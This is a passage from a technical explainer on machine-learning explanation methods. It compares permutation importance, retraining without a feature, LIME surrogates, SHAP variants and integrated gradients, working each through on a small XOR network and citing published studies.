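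Researchers disagree about which result should count as a feature's importance. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou's *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019), a later version of Hooker and Mentch's paper, recommends restricted shuffling or retraining. Zhu and Apley consider restricted shuffling's understatement of correlated features' importance just as serious as extrapolation. In a linear model whose features have a variance of 1, free shuffling gives a feature of weight β an importance of 2β². Restricted shuffling gives it 2β²(1 − ρ²) if it has a correlation of ρ with one other feature. With ρ = 0.9, restricted shuffling gives a feature of weight 1 an importance of 0.38, less than the 0.5 it gives an independent feature with half the weight.

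Part of the disagreement comes from different aims. Hooker and colleagues want to learn about the process that produced the data, and they distinguish this from a "model audit", which only summarises what a fixed model does. In an audit, a network's strange output for an impossible row is real behaviour, though it may never matter in use. It would matter if the correlation between features broke down, for instance because a sensor failed or someone began to control one feature separately.

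An auditor who wants to know whether a network uses a forbidden column should shuffle that column freely. Restricted shuffling could give the column an importance of 0 merely because another column carries the same information. Comparing the network's outputs before and after the shuffle is also safer than relying on accuracy, which does not change if the outputs move without crossing the boundary between classes. Restricted shuffling suits a hospital that wants to know whether an expensive test adds anything to the measurements it already has.

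Burk and colleagues' software also offers an intermediate method called relative importance, in which the user chooses the features whose relationship with the shuffled column should be preserved. This amounts to free shuffling if the user chooses none and restricted shuffling if the user chooses all the others.

Zhu and Apley propose a way to measure a network's reliance on a feature without moving inputs far into regions with no data. Their method moves the feature in small steps between neighbouring values, while the other features keep values from real examples near that point. It adds up the output changes along many such paths and takes the variance of the totals. In their test with 100 networks, the most extreme pair of importances was 0.20 and 0.38, compared with 0.20 and 0.93 for shuffling.

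The choice of method does not always change the ranking. Zhu and Apley trained a network on 17,333 hours of bicycle rentals in Washington, using ten features, several of them strongly correlated. Both methods ranked the hour of the day first by a wide margin, followed by whether it was a working day.

### Retraining without the feature

The other way to avoid impossible rows is to train a second network without the column and compare the errors. Statisticians call this leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO:

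LOCO_j = error of the network trained without feature j − error of the original network

For XOR, a network trained on x2 alone can only guess, so its accuracy is 0.5, the same as the original network's after shuffling x1. Their squared errors differ, because the retrained network can always output 0.5, for an error of 0.25, while the original still outputs 0 or 1 after the shuffle and is wrong half of the time, for an error of 0.5. Hooker and colleagues show that, with squared error, retraining and restricted shuffling estimate the same quantity, apart from this factor of two.

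Retraining without an input also measures the information that no other input provides, so the result describes the data more than the original network. ELI5's guide gives this as one of two reasons to shuffle instead. If x1 has an exact copy, a network trained without x1 uses the copy and performs just as well, however heavily the original network relied on x1. Hooker and colleagues found a similar effect in a random forest trained on the bicycle data. Temperature ranked high with shuffling but low after retraining, presumably because the season and other columns carry much the same information.

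The other reason is the computation required, since every feature needs a new network. Training also involves chance, so Burk and colleagues recommend several refits per feature. A hundred features with ten refits each would take 1,000 training runs.

Some researchers shuffle the column before retraining instead of removing it, so that both networks have the same number of inputs. This can make useless features look important. Hooker and colleagues added noise features, each correlated with one real feature but of no further use in predicting the answer, and tested whether the noise features mattered. A sound test at the 5% level should give a false positive about 5% of the time. With shuffled replacements, the rate was often far higher, especially when there were many noise features. It stayed near 5% when the replacements kept their correlations with the real features. Hooker and colleagues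 tested only models made of decision trees, but they expect the problem in any such comparison. They prefer to generate replacements that keep these correlations and then retrain.

Even that method gives two exact copies an importance of 0 each. Hooker and colleagues consider it most reliable to remove or shuffle correlated features in pairs and then retrain. In the XOR example, a network trained without both x1 and x3 has an accuracy of 0.5, which shows that their information mattered.

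## Explaining one prediction with a local surrogate

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains a single prediction, whereas permutation importance covers a whole dataset. LIME fits a simple model, called a local surrogate, near one input and uses the surrogate's coefficients as the explanation. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin proposed the method in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) because a network too complicated to approximate everywhere may still behave almost like a linear model near one input.

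### The method step by step

LIME begins by rewriting the input as a list of ones and zeros that a person can read. For a text, each entry records whether a word is present. For an image, it records whether a patch of similar pixels is visible or greyed out. The network itself may use quite different features. LIME then takes five steps:

1. Perturb the input many times by switching off random entries in the list.
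2. Turn each perturbed list back into a text or image, and query the network for its output.
3. Weight each sample by its closeness to the original input.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a linear one, that predicts the network's outputs from the ones and zeros.
5. Read the coefficients. A positive one means that the surrogate's output is higher when that word or patch is present.

Formally, the explanation of an input x is the simple model g that minimises

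L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), with L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f is the network, z is a perturbed input and z′ is its list of ones and zeros. The weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between x and z grows, and σ is the kernel width. The term Ω(g) penalises the complexity of g. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues let at most K words have non-zero coefficients.

The surrogate learns from the network's outputs rather than the true labels, so LIME needs no labelled data, and a good surrogate also reproduces the network's mistakes. Most of the computing time goes to querying the network. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop, but explaining a prediction from a large image network took about ten minutes.

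"Why Should I Trust You?" also describes two limits. First, the list of ones and zeros, which records only whether each patch is shown or greyed out, may leave out what matters. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", for example, greying out patches can't reveal that rule. Second, if the network is highly non-linear even close to the input, no linear surrogate will be faithful.

### The XOR network with both inputs on

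The example network is small but has problems of both scale and interaction. Its output is 0 when both inputs are on, and LIME can produce only four different samples. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) shows that LIME's default weight for tabular data is exp(−k/(2ν²)), where k is the number of features that changed and ν is the kernel width. Each flipped input therefore multiplies the weight by the same factor, a = exp(−1/(2ν²)). The original formula lacks the 2, so kernel widths in the two formulas are not directly comparable.

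| x1 | x2 | Weight | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | a | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | a | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | a² | 0 |

These weights make the two inputs uncorrelated, so the coefficient of x1 is the weighted average output with x1 on minus the weighted average with x1 off. These averages are a/(1 + a) and a/(a + a²) = 1/(1 + a), respectively, so the coefficient is −(1 − a)/(1 + a). The coefficient of x2 is the same. The surrogate's R², computed with the same weights, is (1 − a)²/(1 + a²).

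| a | Kernel width ν | Coefficient of each input | R² | Surrogate's output with both inputs on | Surrogate's output with both inputs off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unlimited | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | −0.33 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | −0.82 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 1.65 |

The network outputs 0 in both cases in the last two columns. When a is 1, all four rows count equally, so the surrogate is the same best-fitting linear model as before, which always outputs 0.5. As a falls, the coefficients approach −1, which is the true effect of switching on one input while the other is on.

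But the surrogate with a = 0.1 is also the least accurate one when both inputs are switched off. It predicts 1.65, while the network outputs 0. This error barely lowers R² because that row has less than 1% of the total weight.

The coefficients also apply only to this input. If x1 is on and x2 is off, the network outputs 1, and flipping either one lowers the output to 0. With a = 0.5, LIME would then give +0.33 to both "x1 is on" and "x2 is off".

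### The kernel width

The kernel width sets the size of the neighbourhood in which the surrogate has to imitate the network. The LIME package's documentation gives the default for tabular data as 0.75 times the square root of the number of features. For the XOR network this is 1.06, so *a*, the weight of a point at distance 1, is about 0.64. With this width, LIME would produce coefficients of −0.22 and an R² of only 0.09.

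This default width is hardly local. It grows with the number of features, so a sample that differs from the input in every feature always keeps about 41% of the weight of an unchanged one. Garreau and von Luxburg give a slightly wider default, √(0.75d) for d features, which would give such a sample 51%.

For text, LIME weights each altered copy by its cosine distance from the original, which depends only on the share of distinct words deleted. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) gives the default kernel width as 0.25, so a text that has lost half of its distinct words has a weight of 0.50.

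Changing the width can even reverse an explanation. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's examples, the word "came" has a negative coefficient at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. Garreau and von Luxburg found a similar sign change in a model of wine quality. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width, and practice varies widely. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, a 2026 paper, used a width of 0.1 and 200 samples per explanation. LIME's defaults are a width of 2.4 for ten features and 5,000 samples. The two widths may apply to distances on different scales, but a reader who sees only "LIME" in a paper can't assume the default settings.

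A very narrow kernel also causes problems, because it gives almost no samples any weight. *GLIME* (2023) derives a number of samples that is enough to guarantee a given precision, and this number includes the factor exp(4/σ²), where σ is the kernel width. Halving the width from 1 to 0.5 multiplies that factor by about 160,000. This is a worst-case guarantee, and LIME may need far fewer samples in practice, but it still needs more as the kernel narrows.

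LIME's default regression also includes a small penalty on large coefficients. With a normal width and 5,000 samples, the penalty is negligible. But for the XOR network at a width of 0.1, flipping one input would reduce a sample's weight to about 10⁻²², and the penalty would push both coefficients to 0. The user would see the same explanation as with an unlimited width, where the coefficients are 0 because all samples count equally and the effects of the flips cancel.

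### A text explanation with ELI5

ELI5's TextExplainer tutorial demonstrates the method on a realistic model. The model sorts newsgroup posts into atheism, computer graphics, medicine and Christianity, and gets 89% of the test posts right. It compresses each post to 100 numbers, then applies a support vector machine that draws curved boundaries between the classes, so individual words have no weights of their own.

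Because TextExplainer needs only class probabilities, the procedure applies unchanged to an MLP. With ELI5, the code would be:

```
te = TextExplainer(random_state=42)
te.fit(doc, mlp_pipeline.predict_proba)
te.show_prediction()
te.metrics_
```

TextExplainer creates 5,000 distorted copies of the post by deleting random words. It weights them by plain cosine similarity unless the user sets a kernel width. By default, a copy with half its words missing has a weight of 0.71, so the neighbourhood is even wider than in the LIME package. The default surrogate is a logistic regression on single words and pairs of neighbouring words.

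The model classifies the post about kidney stones as medicine with a probability of 0.995. The surrogate highlights words such as "kidney", "stones", "medication" and "pain". To check the explanation, ELI5's developers deleted six of the highlighted words from the post and ran the original model again. The probability of medicine fell to 0.376, below the 0.414 for Christianity.

This is good evidence that the words affect the model's prediction. Deleting many words at random had a much smaller effect, since the probability of medicine averaged about 0.92 over the distorted copies.

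TextExplainer also reports two measures of how well the surrogate imitates the model. The score, here 0.986, is the weighted share of distorted texts to which both assign the same class. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, here 0.020, compares their probabilities and is 0 for a perfect match.

The score is weak evidence of a good surrogate, because the model still classifies nearly all of the distorted copies as medicine, and almost any surrogate would score well on this post. The small decision tree that the tutorial also uses as a surrogate scores 0.984, even though all four of its leaves give medicine the highest probability and it therefore always predicts medicine. KL divergence is more informative here, since the tree's value of 0.038 is nearly twice that of the default surrogate.

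The tree also shows that a surrogate with good scores can be wrong about a particular change. It predicts a probability of about 0.65 when both "kidney" and "pain" are missing, but when ELI5's developers deleted only those two words, the model's probability was 0.894. The tree's figure is lower probably because it is an average over texts that had usually lost many other words too.

### A failure that the score reveals

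The tutorial then applies TextExplainer to an artificial classifier that labels a text as medicine if it contains the word "medication" or has an odd number of characters, and as atheism otherwise. The surrogate correctly highlights "medication", but it cannot represent the length rule because its only features are words and word pairs.

This time the score is 0.79 and the KL divergence is 0.33, which ELI5's developers treat as a warning. Always answering "medicine" would score roughly as well. About 60% of the distorted texts, by weight, still contain "medication", and about half of the others have an odd length, so that answer would be right about 80% of the time.

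When the developers added features for odd and even length to the surrogate, the score rose to 1.0 and the KL divergence fell to 0.025. They could fix the surrogate only because they knew what was missing. A user can infer from a low score that the explanation is incomplete, but cannot tell from it which feature to add.

### A failure that the score hides

Another classifier in the tutorial uses fragments of four or five characters instead of whole words. ELI5 can read its weights directly, so the developers could compare TextExplainer's result with the correct explanation. With default settings, the score was 0.92 and the KL divergence was 0.020, the same as in the good case. The explanation highlighted plausible whole words, although the classifier does not use them.

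The scores are high because ELI5 tests the surrogate on the same kind of distorted text it was fitted on. According to ELI5's source code, TextExplainer fits the surrogate on 70% of the distorted texts and tests it on the other 30%, and all of these texts are made by deleting whole words. Deleting "medication" removes all of its fragments together, so no text in the test can show which fragments mattered. The surrogate therefore predicts well how the model responds to deleted words, but it cannot predict how the model responds to misspelled ones.

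Suppose that both inputs to the XOR network are on and a sampling scheme changes only x1. The surrogate 1 − x1 then matches the network on every sample and has an R² of 1, but it leaves out x2. New samples from the same scheme would also give an R² of 1.

ELI5 can delete single characters instead, which allows many more possible changes. With 5,000 samples, the score fell to 0.56, although the surrogate did pick out the first part of "medication" among a lot of noise. With 50,000 samples, the score rose to 0.86, but explaining this one post took longer than training the classifier.

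Sampling can also produce a high score if it changes the texts too little. When the developers replaced at most three characters per text, the score was 0.999 because hardly any text changed class. But the KL divergence was 0.71, and the surrogate assigned the medicine class a probability of 0.958, while the classifier assigned it 0.565.

A user should therefore choose perturbations that vary what the network might be using. If word order could matter, for instance, the surrogate needs features for word position, which ELI5 offers as an option. If the samples don't vary what the network is using, the scores won't show that the choice was wrong.

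### What a surrogate's score measures

For tabular data, the LIME package reports R² instead of accuracy. The XOR example with x2 held fixed is one reason to doubt that a high R² means a good explanation, but some users take a high value as proof. For example, *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), which applies LIME to energy systems, treats a high local R² as showing that the coefficients represent the model's local behaviour well.

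Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, trained an MLP with two hidden layers of 50 units on artificial data with two features. He picked 50 points where the network's predicted probability was close to 0.5 and fitted a logistic regression around each, using samples spread with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. He then measured the average squared difference between the two models' probabilities on new samples.

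| Distance from the explained point | Share of samples | Average squared difference |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.0437 |
| All samples | 100% | 0.0536 |

The surrogate's error close to the explained point was about twice its overall error, which mostly reflects samples further away. At the explained points themselves, its probability differed from the network's by 0.19 on average. These points all lay on the boundary between the classes, where the network's output presumably changes fastest, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere. But such borderline decisions are often the ones users most want explained.

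Burger also compared each surrogate with a constant prediction, the network's average probability over the samples used for fitting. The surrogate's error was about 74% lower than the constant's over the whole neighbourhood, but only 26% lower within 0.3 of the explained point. A comparison like this would have shown that the 0.986 score in ELI5's tutorial was uninformative.

Two surrogates that imitate a model equally well can give different explanations. In a test with a random forest and census data, Burger shuffled some or all columns of the samples before fitting the surrogate. The top-ranked feature changed in 16% to 20% of cases, compared with 8% when he only drew a new random sample, as LIME does on each run. Yet the surrogates' average squared error on real records near the input stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066.

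LIME's own sampler did worse in this test, with an error of 0.0172. It draws each feature independently, which can create unlikely combinations, as free shuffling does in permutation importance. A detector that flagged 10% of real records as unusual flagged 36% of LIME's samples. The sampler differed from the others in several ways, so unlikely combinations may not fully explain the larger error. Non-linear surrogates, such as the one in *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025), can also reduce the error.

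### What theory says about the coefficients

For simple models, mathematicians can calculate the coefficients LIME will produce from a large number of samples. Some results are reassuring. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that a feature the model never uses gets a coefficient of 0, apart from sampling noise, and that LIME's explanation of the sum of two models is the sum of its explanations of each. For a linear model, each coefficient is proportional to the model's weight for that feature.

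The factor of proportionality can cause trouble, however. By default, LIME divides each numerical feature into four bins with equal numbers of training examples. A sample's entry for that feature is 1 if its value falls in the same bin as the original input's value. For a linear model with a weight of λ on a feature, the coefficient is

λ × (mean value in the input's own bin − average of the mean values in the other bins)

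Suppose the feature is spread evenly between −10 and 10, and the input's value is 1. With four bins, the input's bin runs from 0 to 5 and has a mean of 2.5, while the other three bins have means of −7.5, −2.5 and 7.5. The coefficient is 3.33λ. With five bins, the input falls in the middle bin, whose mean is 0, and the means of the other bins also average 0, so the coefficient is 0 for any λ.

This formula shows that LIME's default coefficients compare the input's bin with the rest of the feature's range. They are not slopes, so they do not measure the effect of small changes. A user who wants to measure that effect should turn off the bins (`discretize_continuous=False`) and centre the samples on the input (`sample_around_instance=True`), because without bins LIME centres them on the average of the data by default.

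The bins also cause two inputs that fall in the same bins to get the same explanation, even if the network's outputs for them differ. LIME measures distance by counting changed bins, so a faraway bump in the model's output that happens to line up with the input can give a feature a large coefficient where the model is flat. Garreau and von Luxburg expect this to matter less with many features, since such alignments become rarer.

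Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, found a similar weakness in a simplified version of LIME that bases its weights on the actual distance between inputs. For the model 10x1 − 10x2, the coefficients had the right signs but were about 11.4 and −4.1, although both inputs matter equally. Changing the kernel width from 1 to 0.53 removed x2 from the explanation. They conclude that users should not infer much from the size of a coefficient.

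LIME needs no bins for text, because a word is either present or absent. Mardaoui and Garreau studied a rule that returns 1 if a review contains "food", or both "about" and "everything". In a review with 35 distinct words, LIME gave clearly higher coefficients to these three words than to the rest. For images, *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) finds that LIME's coefficients for smooth models resemble integrated gradients summed over each patch.

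Experiments on simple models support the same conclusion. Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees on product reviews, limiting each model to ten words per review. On average, LIME's explanations recovered more than 90% of those words. LIME can therefore find the relevant words when there are few of them, but the researchers did not check the size of the coefficients or test a neural network. Networks can combine many features in ways that neither these experiments nor the theorems about linear models and small trees cover.

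## Explaining one prediction with Shapley values

Shapley values explain a prediction without a kernel width, the setting on which LIME's results depend. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. *shapr* (2025) credits Štrumbelj and Kononenko with first using them to explain predictions, in 2010. Shapley values became popular through SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*.

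### The formula and the properties that single it out

A game has n players and a function v that gives the payoff v(S) of every subset S of them. Player i's marginal contribution to a subset is the change in the payoff when i joins it. The Shapley value is a weighted average of these contributions:

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every subset S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The fraction is the share of all n! orderings of the players in which exactly the members of S come before i. The Shapley value of i is therefore the average change in payoff when i joins, if the players join one at a time in a random order.

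Shapley proved that no other rule has all four of these properties:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the payoff of the whole group minus the payoff of nobody.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every subset get the same value.
- Dummy: a player who adds nothing to any subset gets 0.
- Additivity: if a game's payoffs are the sums of two other games' payoffs, its values are the sums of their values.

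Additivity is the hardest axiom to justify. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) points out that other rules for assigning values to features become possible without it, and that game theorists have called it "mathematically convenient". Additivity is useful when a programmer averages the outputs of several networks, because each feature's value for the average is the average of its values for the separate networks.

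Lundberg and Lee give a different list of conditions: local accuracy (another name for efficiency), missingness (an absent feature gets 0) and consistency. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before to every subset, the feature's value must not fall. They claimed that only the Shapley value meets all three conditions. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found a counterexample, a rule that always adds the features in the same order. For the product x1·x2·x3, with every input on and a background where inputs are almost always off, this rule gives the last feature nearly the whole output of 1, while the Shapley value gives each feature about a third. The proof therefore also needs symmetry, but the mistake doesn't affect the values that SHAP computes.

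### How SHAP turns a network into a game

In SHAP, the players are the features of one input x, and v(S) is the network's output when only the features in S are known. The absent features take their values from the background data:

v(S) = average over background rows z of f(features in S from x, the rest from z)

When no features are known, v is the average output over the background, and when all are known, it is the prediction. The table shows this calculation for the XOR network with both inputs on, first with all four input pairs as the background and then with only (0, 0).

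| Features known | Rows the network receives, with four pairs as background | v, four pairs | v, (0, 0) alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0 |
| x1 | (1, 0) and (1, 1), twice each | 0.5 | 1 |
| x2 | (0, 1) and (1, 1), twice each | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | (1, 1), four times | 0 | 0 |

With two features, x1 joins first in half of the orderings and second in the other half, so its value is

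φ_1 = ½ [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({1, 2}) − v({2})]

With four pairs as background, the Shapley value of x1 is ½(0.5 − 0.5) + ½(0 − 0.5) = −0.25. x2 has the same value, and the two add up to −0.5, the difference between the prediction of 0 and the average of 0.5. With (0, 0) as background, the value of x1 is ½(1 − 0) + ½(0 − 1) = 0. Switching x1 on raises the output by 1 if x2 is off and lowers it by 1 if x2 is on, so the two effects cancel.

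Shapley values therefore depend on the choice of background. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about k-means, a common way to save time by replacing the background rows with the centres of a few clusters. In the example, a single cluster would have its centre at (0.5, 0.5), where the network outputs 1, although the average output over the four rows is 0.5. Each input's value would then be −0.5, twice as large as before. SHAP's tutorials often use a random sample of 100 rows instead, and a new sample gives somewhat different values.

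An equal split can also hide differences between inputs. Kumar and colleagues consider a model that multiplies independent features that each average 0. The product averages 0 unless every feature is known, so all features get the same share of the output. If the inputs are 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each input gets 0.5, even though one input is a hundred times the other.

People seem to find such splits fair. Lundberg and Lee asked 30 people to divide a sickness score between two symptoms. The score was 5 for a fever or a cough alone, 2 for both and 0 for neither. For a patient with both, SHAP gives each symptom 1, and people's most common answer was much closer to SHAP's than to those of other methods. The test shows only how people divide credit when they already know the scoring rule.

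### Why exact values are expensive

A set of n features has 2^n subsets, and each subset requires a network output for every background row. With 30 features and 100 rows, a single explanation requires more than 100 billion outputs. In Hwang and colleagues' tests on credit data with only ten features, explaining 9,000 predictions took about 24 hours on one graphics processor.

Exact Shapley values are quick to compute for linear models and trees. In a linear model, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between the feature's value and its background average. For neural networks in general, computing exact values is #P-hard, which means computer scientists expect no method to be fast in every case.

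### KernelSHAP: sampling subsets

KernelSHAP uses Lundberg and Lee's finding that Shapley values are the coefficients of a particular linear surrogate, fitted to the payoffs v(S) with the weight

(n − 1) / [ C(n, s) × s × (n − s) ]

Here s is the size of the subset and C(n, s) is the number of subsets of that size. The weight is largest when very few or nearly all features are known. It is infinite for the empty set and the full set, so the surrogate must match the network exactly in both cases.

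The main difference from LIME is that KernelSHAP's surrogate has to match the model at both the background and the input being explained. With (0, 0) as background, KernelSHAP uses the same four rows of the XOR table as LIME, but its surrogate has to output 0 at both (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the two coefficients must add up to 0. Since the inputs play the same role, both coefficients are 0, compared with −0.22 from LIME's default settings.

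With many features, KernelSHAP fits the surrogate to a sample of subsets. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, describe how it chooses them:

1. Pick a size s with a probability proportional to 1/[s(n − s)]. With 20 features, size 1 is about five times as likely as size 10.
2. Pick a random subset of that size, and also use its complement, the subset of all the other features.
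3. If the budget is large enough to cover every subset of some size, use them all instead of sampling.

Musco and Witter's alternative, Leverage SHAP, samples feature subsets of every size equally often. They prove that a number of model evaluations roughly proportional to n log n, where n is the number of features, is enough to produce a surrogate that fits nearly as well as the exact one. In their experiments, its error was about half that of the SHAP library's version.

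*PolySHAP* (2026) instead adds interaction terms to the surrogate and then divides each term's coefficient among its features. In the XOR example with four background pairs, the payoffs are exactly 0.5 − 0.5z₁z₂, where each z is 1 if that input is known and 0 if it isn't. Splitting the −0.5 coefficient equally gives each input −0.25 again. In *PolySHAP*'s tests, adding any number of interactions made the estimates more accurate.

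### DeepSHAP: working back through the layers

DeepSHAP is faster because it uses the network's weights. It compares the input with one background row at a time:

1. Run the network on both, and record what goes into and comes out of each hidden unit.
2. For each unit, divide the change in its output by the change in its input. This ratio is the unit's multiplier.
3. Working back from the output, multiply the weights and multipliers along each path to a feature, and add up the paths.
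4. Multiply each feature's total by the difference between its value in the input and in the background row.

The last step is to average the results over the background rows. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) proves that this averaging is correct for exact Shapley values. According to *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2025), DeepSHAP needs one backward pass through the network per background row. In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) found DeepSHAP about ten times as fast as model-agnostic methods.

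When the XOR network's input changes from the background row (0, 0) to (1, 1), the first hidden unit's input and output both rise from 0 to 2, so its multiplier is 1. The second unit's input rises from −1 to 1, but its output rises only from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is ½. Each feature's total is 1 × 1 − 2 × ½ = 0, which is the exact Shapley value.

DeepSHAP is an approximation, and it fails elsewhere on the same network. At (1, 0), with four pairs as background, the exact values are 0.25 each, but DeepSHAP gives 0.5 to x1 and 0 to x2. The error comes from the background row (0, 1). Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) have one input on, so neither hidden unit changes between them and the ratio in step 2 is 0/0. SHAP's code then uses the unit's slope, which gives +1 to x1 and −1 to x2. The exact calculation changes one input at a time, passing through (0, 0) or (1, 1), and averages over both orders, which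 gives 0 to each input.

DeepSHAP's values can also depend on the order in which the network performs its calculations. Sundararajan and Najmi use the example of a product of three inputs, all on, with a baseline where all are off. If the network multiplies x1 and x2 first, DeepSHAP assigns a quarter to each of them and a half to x3. If it multiplies x2 and x3 first, x1 gets a half and the other two get a quarter each. Both results have the right total, so checking the total would not reveal the problem, but comparing a few DeepSHAP explanations with KernelSHAP's would.

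### Exact values and guaranteed limits for networks

*Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) computes exact Shapley values without listing every subset. Its algorithm starts with all subsets in one group and passes ranges of numbers, instead of single numbers, through the layers to calculate upper and lower bounds on a feature's marginal contribution that hold for the whole group. It then splits the group according to whether a subset contains some other feature, recalculates the bounds for each part and repeats. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and once a feature's contribution is linear across a group, the bounds meet and the group needs no more splitting.

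On tabular data, the new algorithm computed exact values for networks with up to 25 features, taking about five minutes per prediction at 25. The SHAP library's exact method was faster up to about 20 features but ran out of memory beyond that. For a network with 60 features, the new algorithm took 13 seconds to find each value to within 10% of the network's output, but could not get to within 1% in ten minutes. On three other datasets with fewer than 60 features, it found no useful bounds on the values.

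The number of features is therefore a poor guide to how hard exact Shapley values are to compute. For an image classifier, Boetius and colleagues divided a handwritten digit into 64 patches and computed exact values in 34 seconds, because many subsets of patches gave the same output. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) proves that for networks whose weights and hidden values are all +1 or −1, exact computation is manageable if the layers have a fixed width, but remains hard for wide networks even if the number of layers is fixed.

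Other methods gain speed by training a second model. FastSHAP, which *OperatorSHAP* (2026) describes, trains a network that returns all of an input's Shapley values at once. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) computes exact values for a simpler model trained to imitate the original, so any error in the imitation carries over to the explanation. The paper reports speeds 25 to 1,000 times those of sampling methods, with similar accuracy.

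### Gradients and integrated gradients

Computing the gradient doesn't require evaluating subsets of features. The gradient is the list of slopes ∂f/∂x_i. Each slope measures how fast the output changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. At (1, 1), both hidden units of the XOR network are active, so each input has a slope of 1 − 2 = −1. Software can compute all the slopes in one backward pass.

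An input's gradient can be zero even when the input has changed the output, because the output has since levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although only x can account for the output being 1 instead of 0.

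Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slope along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x and multiplies it by the distance the feature moved:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

In the flat example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 for the rest, so the result is 2 × ½ = 1, the full change in the output.

For the XOR network, the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) passes through the points (t, t). Until t = ½, only the first hidden unit is active, and the output's slope with respect to each input is 1. After that, both hidden units are active and each slope is −1. Each slope averages 0 along the line, so each input gets an attribution of 0.

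| Method at (1, 1) | Value of each input | What the value describes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −1 | The effect of a tiny change from (1, 1), per unit of change |
| SHAP, four pairs as background | −0.25 | A half share of the drop from the average output, 0.5, to 0 |
| SHAP, (0, 0) as background | 0 | A half share of the difference between two outputs of 0 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 0 | The rise and fall along the line, added together |

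All of these numbers are correct. The gradient describes how the output changes near (1, 1), where raising either input lowers it. The other values describe how the output changes between another point and (1, 1), and the output at (0, 0) is the same as at (1, 1).

SHAP and integrated gradients agree here partly because the two inputs have equal values. At (1, 0.5), where the network outputs 0.5, SHAP with (0, 0) as background attributes 0.5 to the first input and 0 to the second, while integrated gradients attribute 0.33 and 0.17. Sundararajan and Najmi explain the difference using a cube with the baseline and the input at opposite corners. Shapley values average over routes along the edges, where one feature at a time switches from its baseline value to its input value, while integrated gradients follow the diagonal, where all features change together.

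These routes also differ in the inputs they give the network and the number of calls they need. For a photograph and a black baseline, integrated gradients use darker versions of the picture, while Shapley values use pictures with some pixels blacked out, which are probably less like the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues needed 20 to 300 calls for integrated gradients, but Shapley values need 10,000 for a single ordering of the pixels in a 100 by 100 image.

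Both methods have all four of the usual properties, so Sundararajan and Najmi show that choosing between them depends on additional conditions. One condition that favours integrated gradients requires credit to be proportional to the inputs' values when a function depends only on the sum of its inputs and the baseline is zero. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that other researchers found counterexamples to the original claims that integrated gradients are unique, and offer four new sets of conditions that only integrated gradients satisfy.

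### Filling absent features independently or conditionally

SHAP as described so far fills in absent features with values from background rows, ignoring the known features. This is independent filling, which papers also call marginal or interventional. Lundberg and Lee instead define SHAP using the average output over cases that match x on the known features, E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], and use independent filling only as an approximation. Researchers call their definition conditional or observational.

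The two definitions agree for the XOR network with four background pairs because the inputs are unrelated. They give different values if we add x3, the copy of x1 from the discussion of permutation importance. The table shows the Shapley values for the row where all three inputs are on, for two of the networks from that discussion.

| Filling | Network uses | x1 | x3 (copy of x1) | x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
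| Independent | x1 alone | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Independent | 2x1 − x3 | −0.29 | 0.08 | −0.29 |
| Conditional | Either | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.33 |

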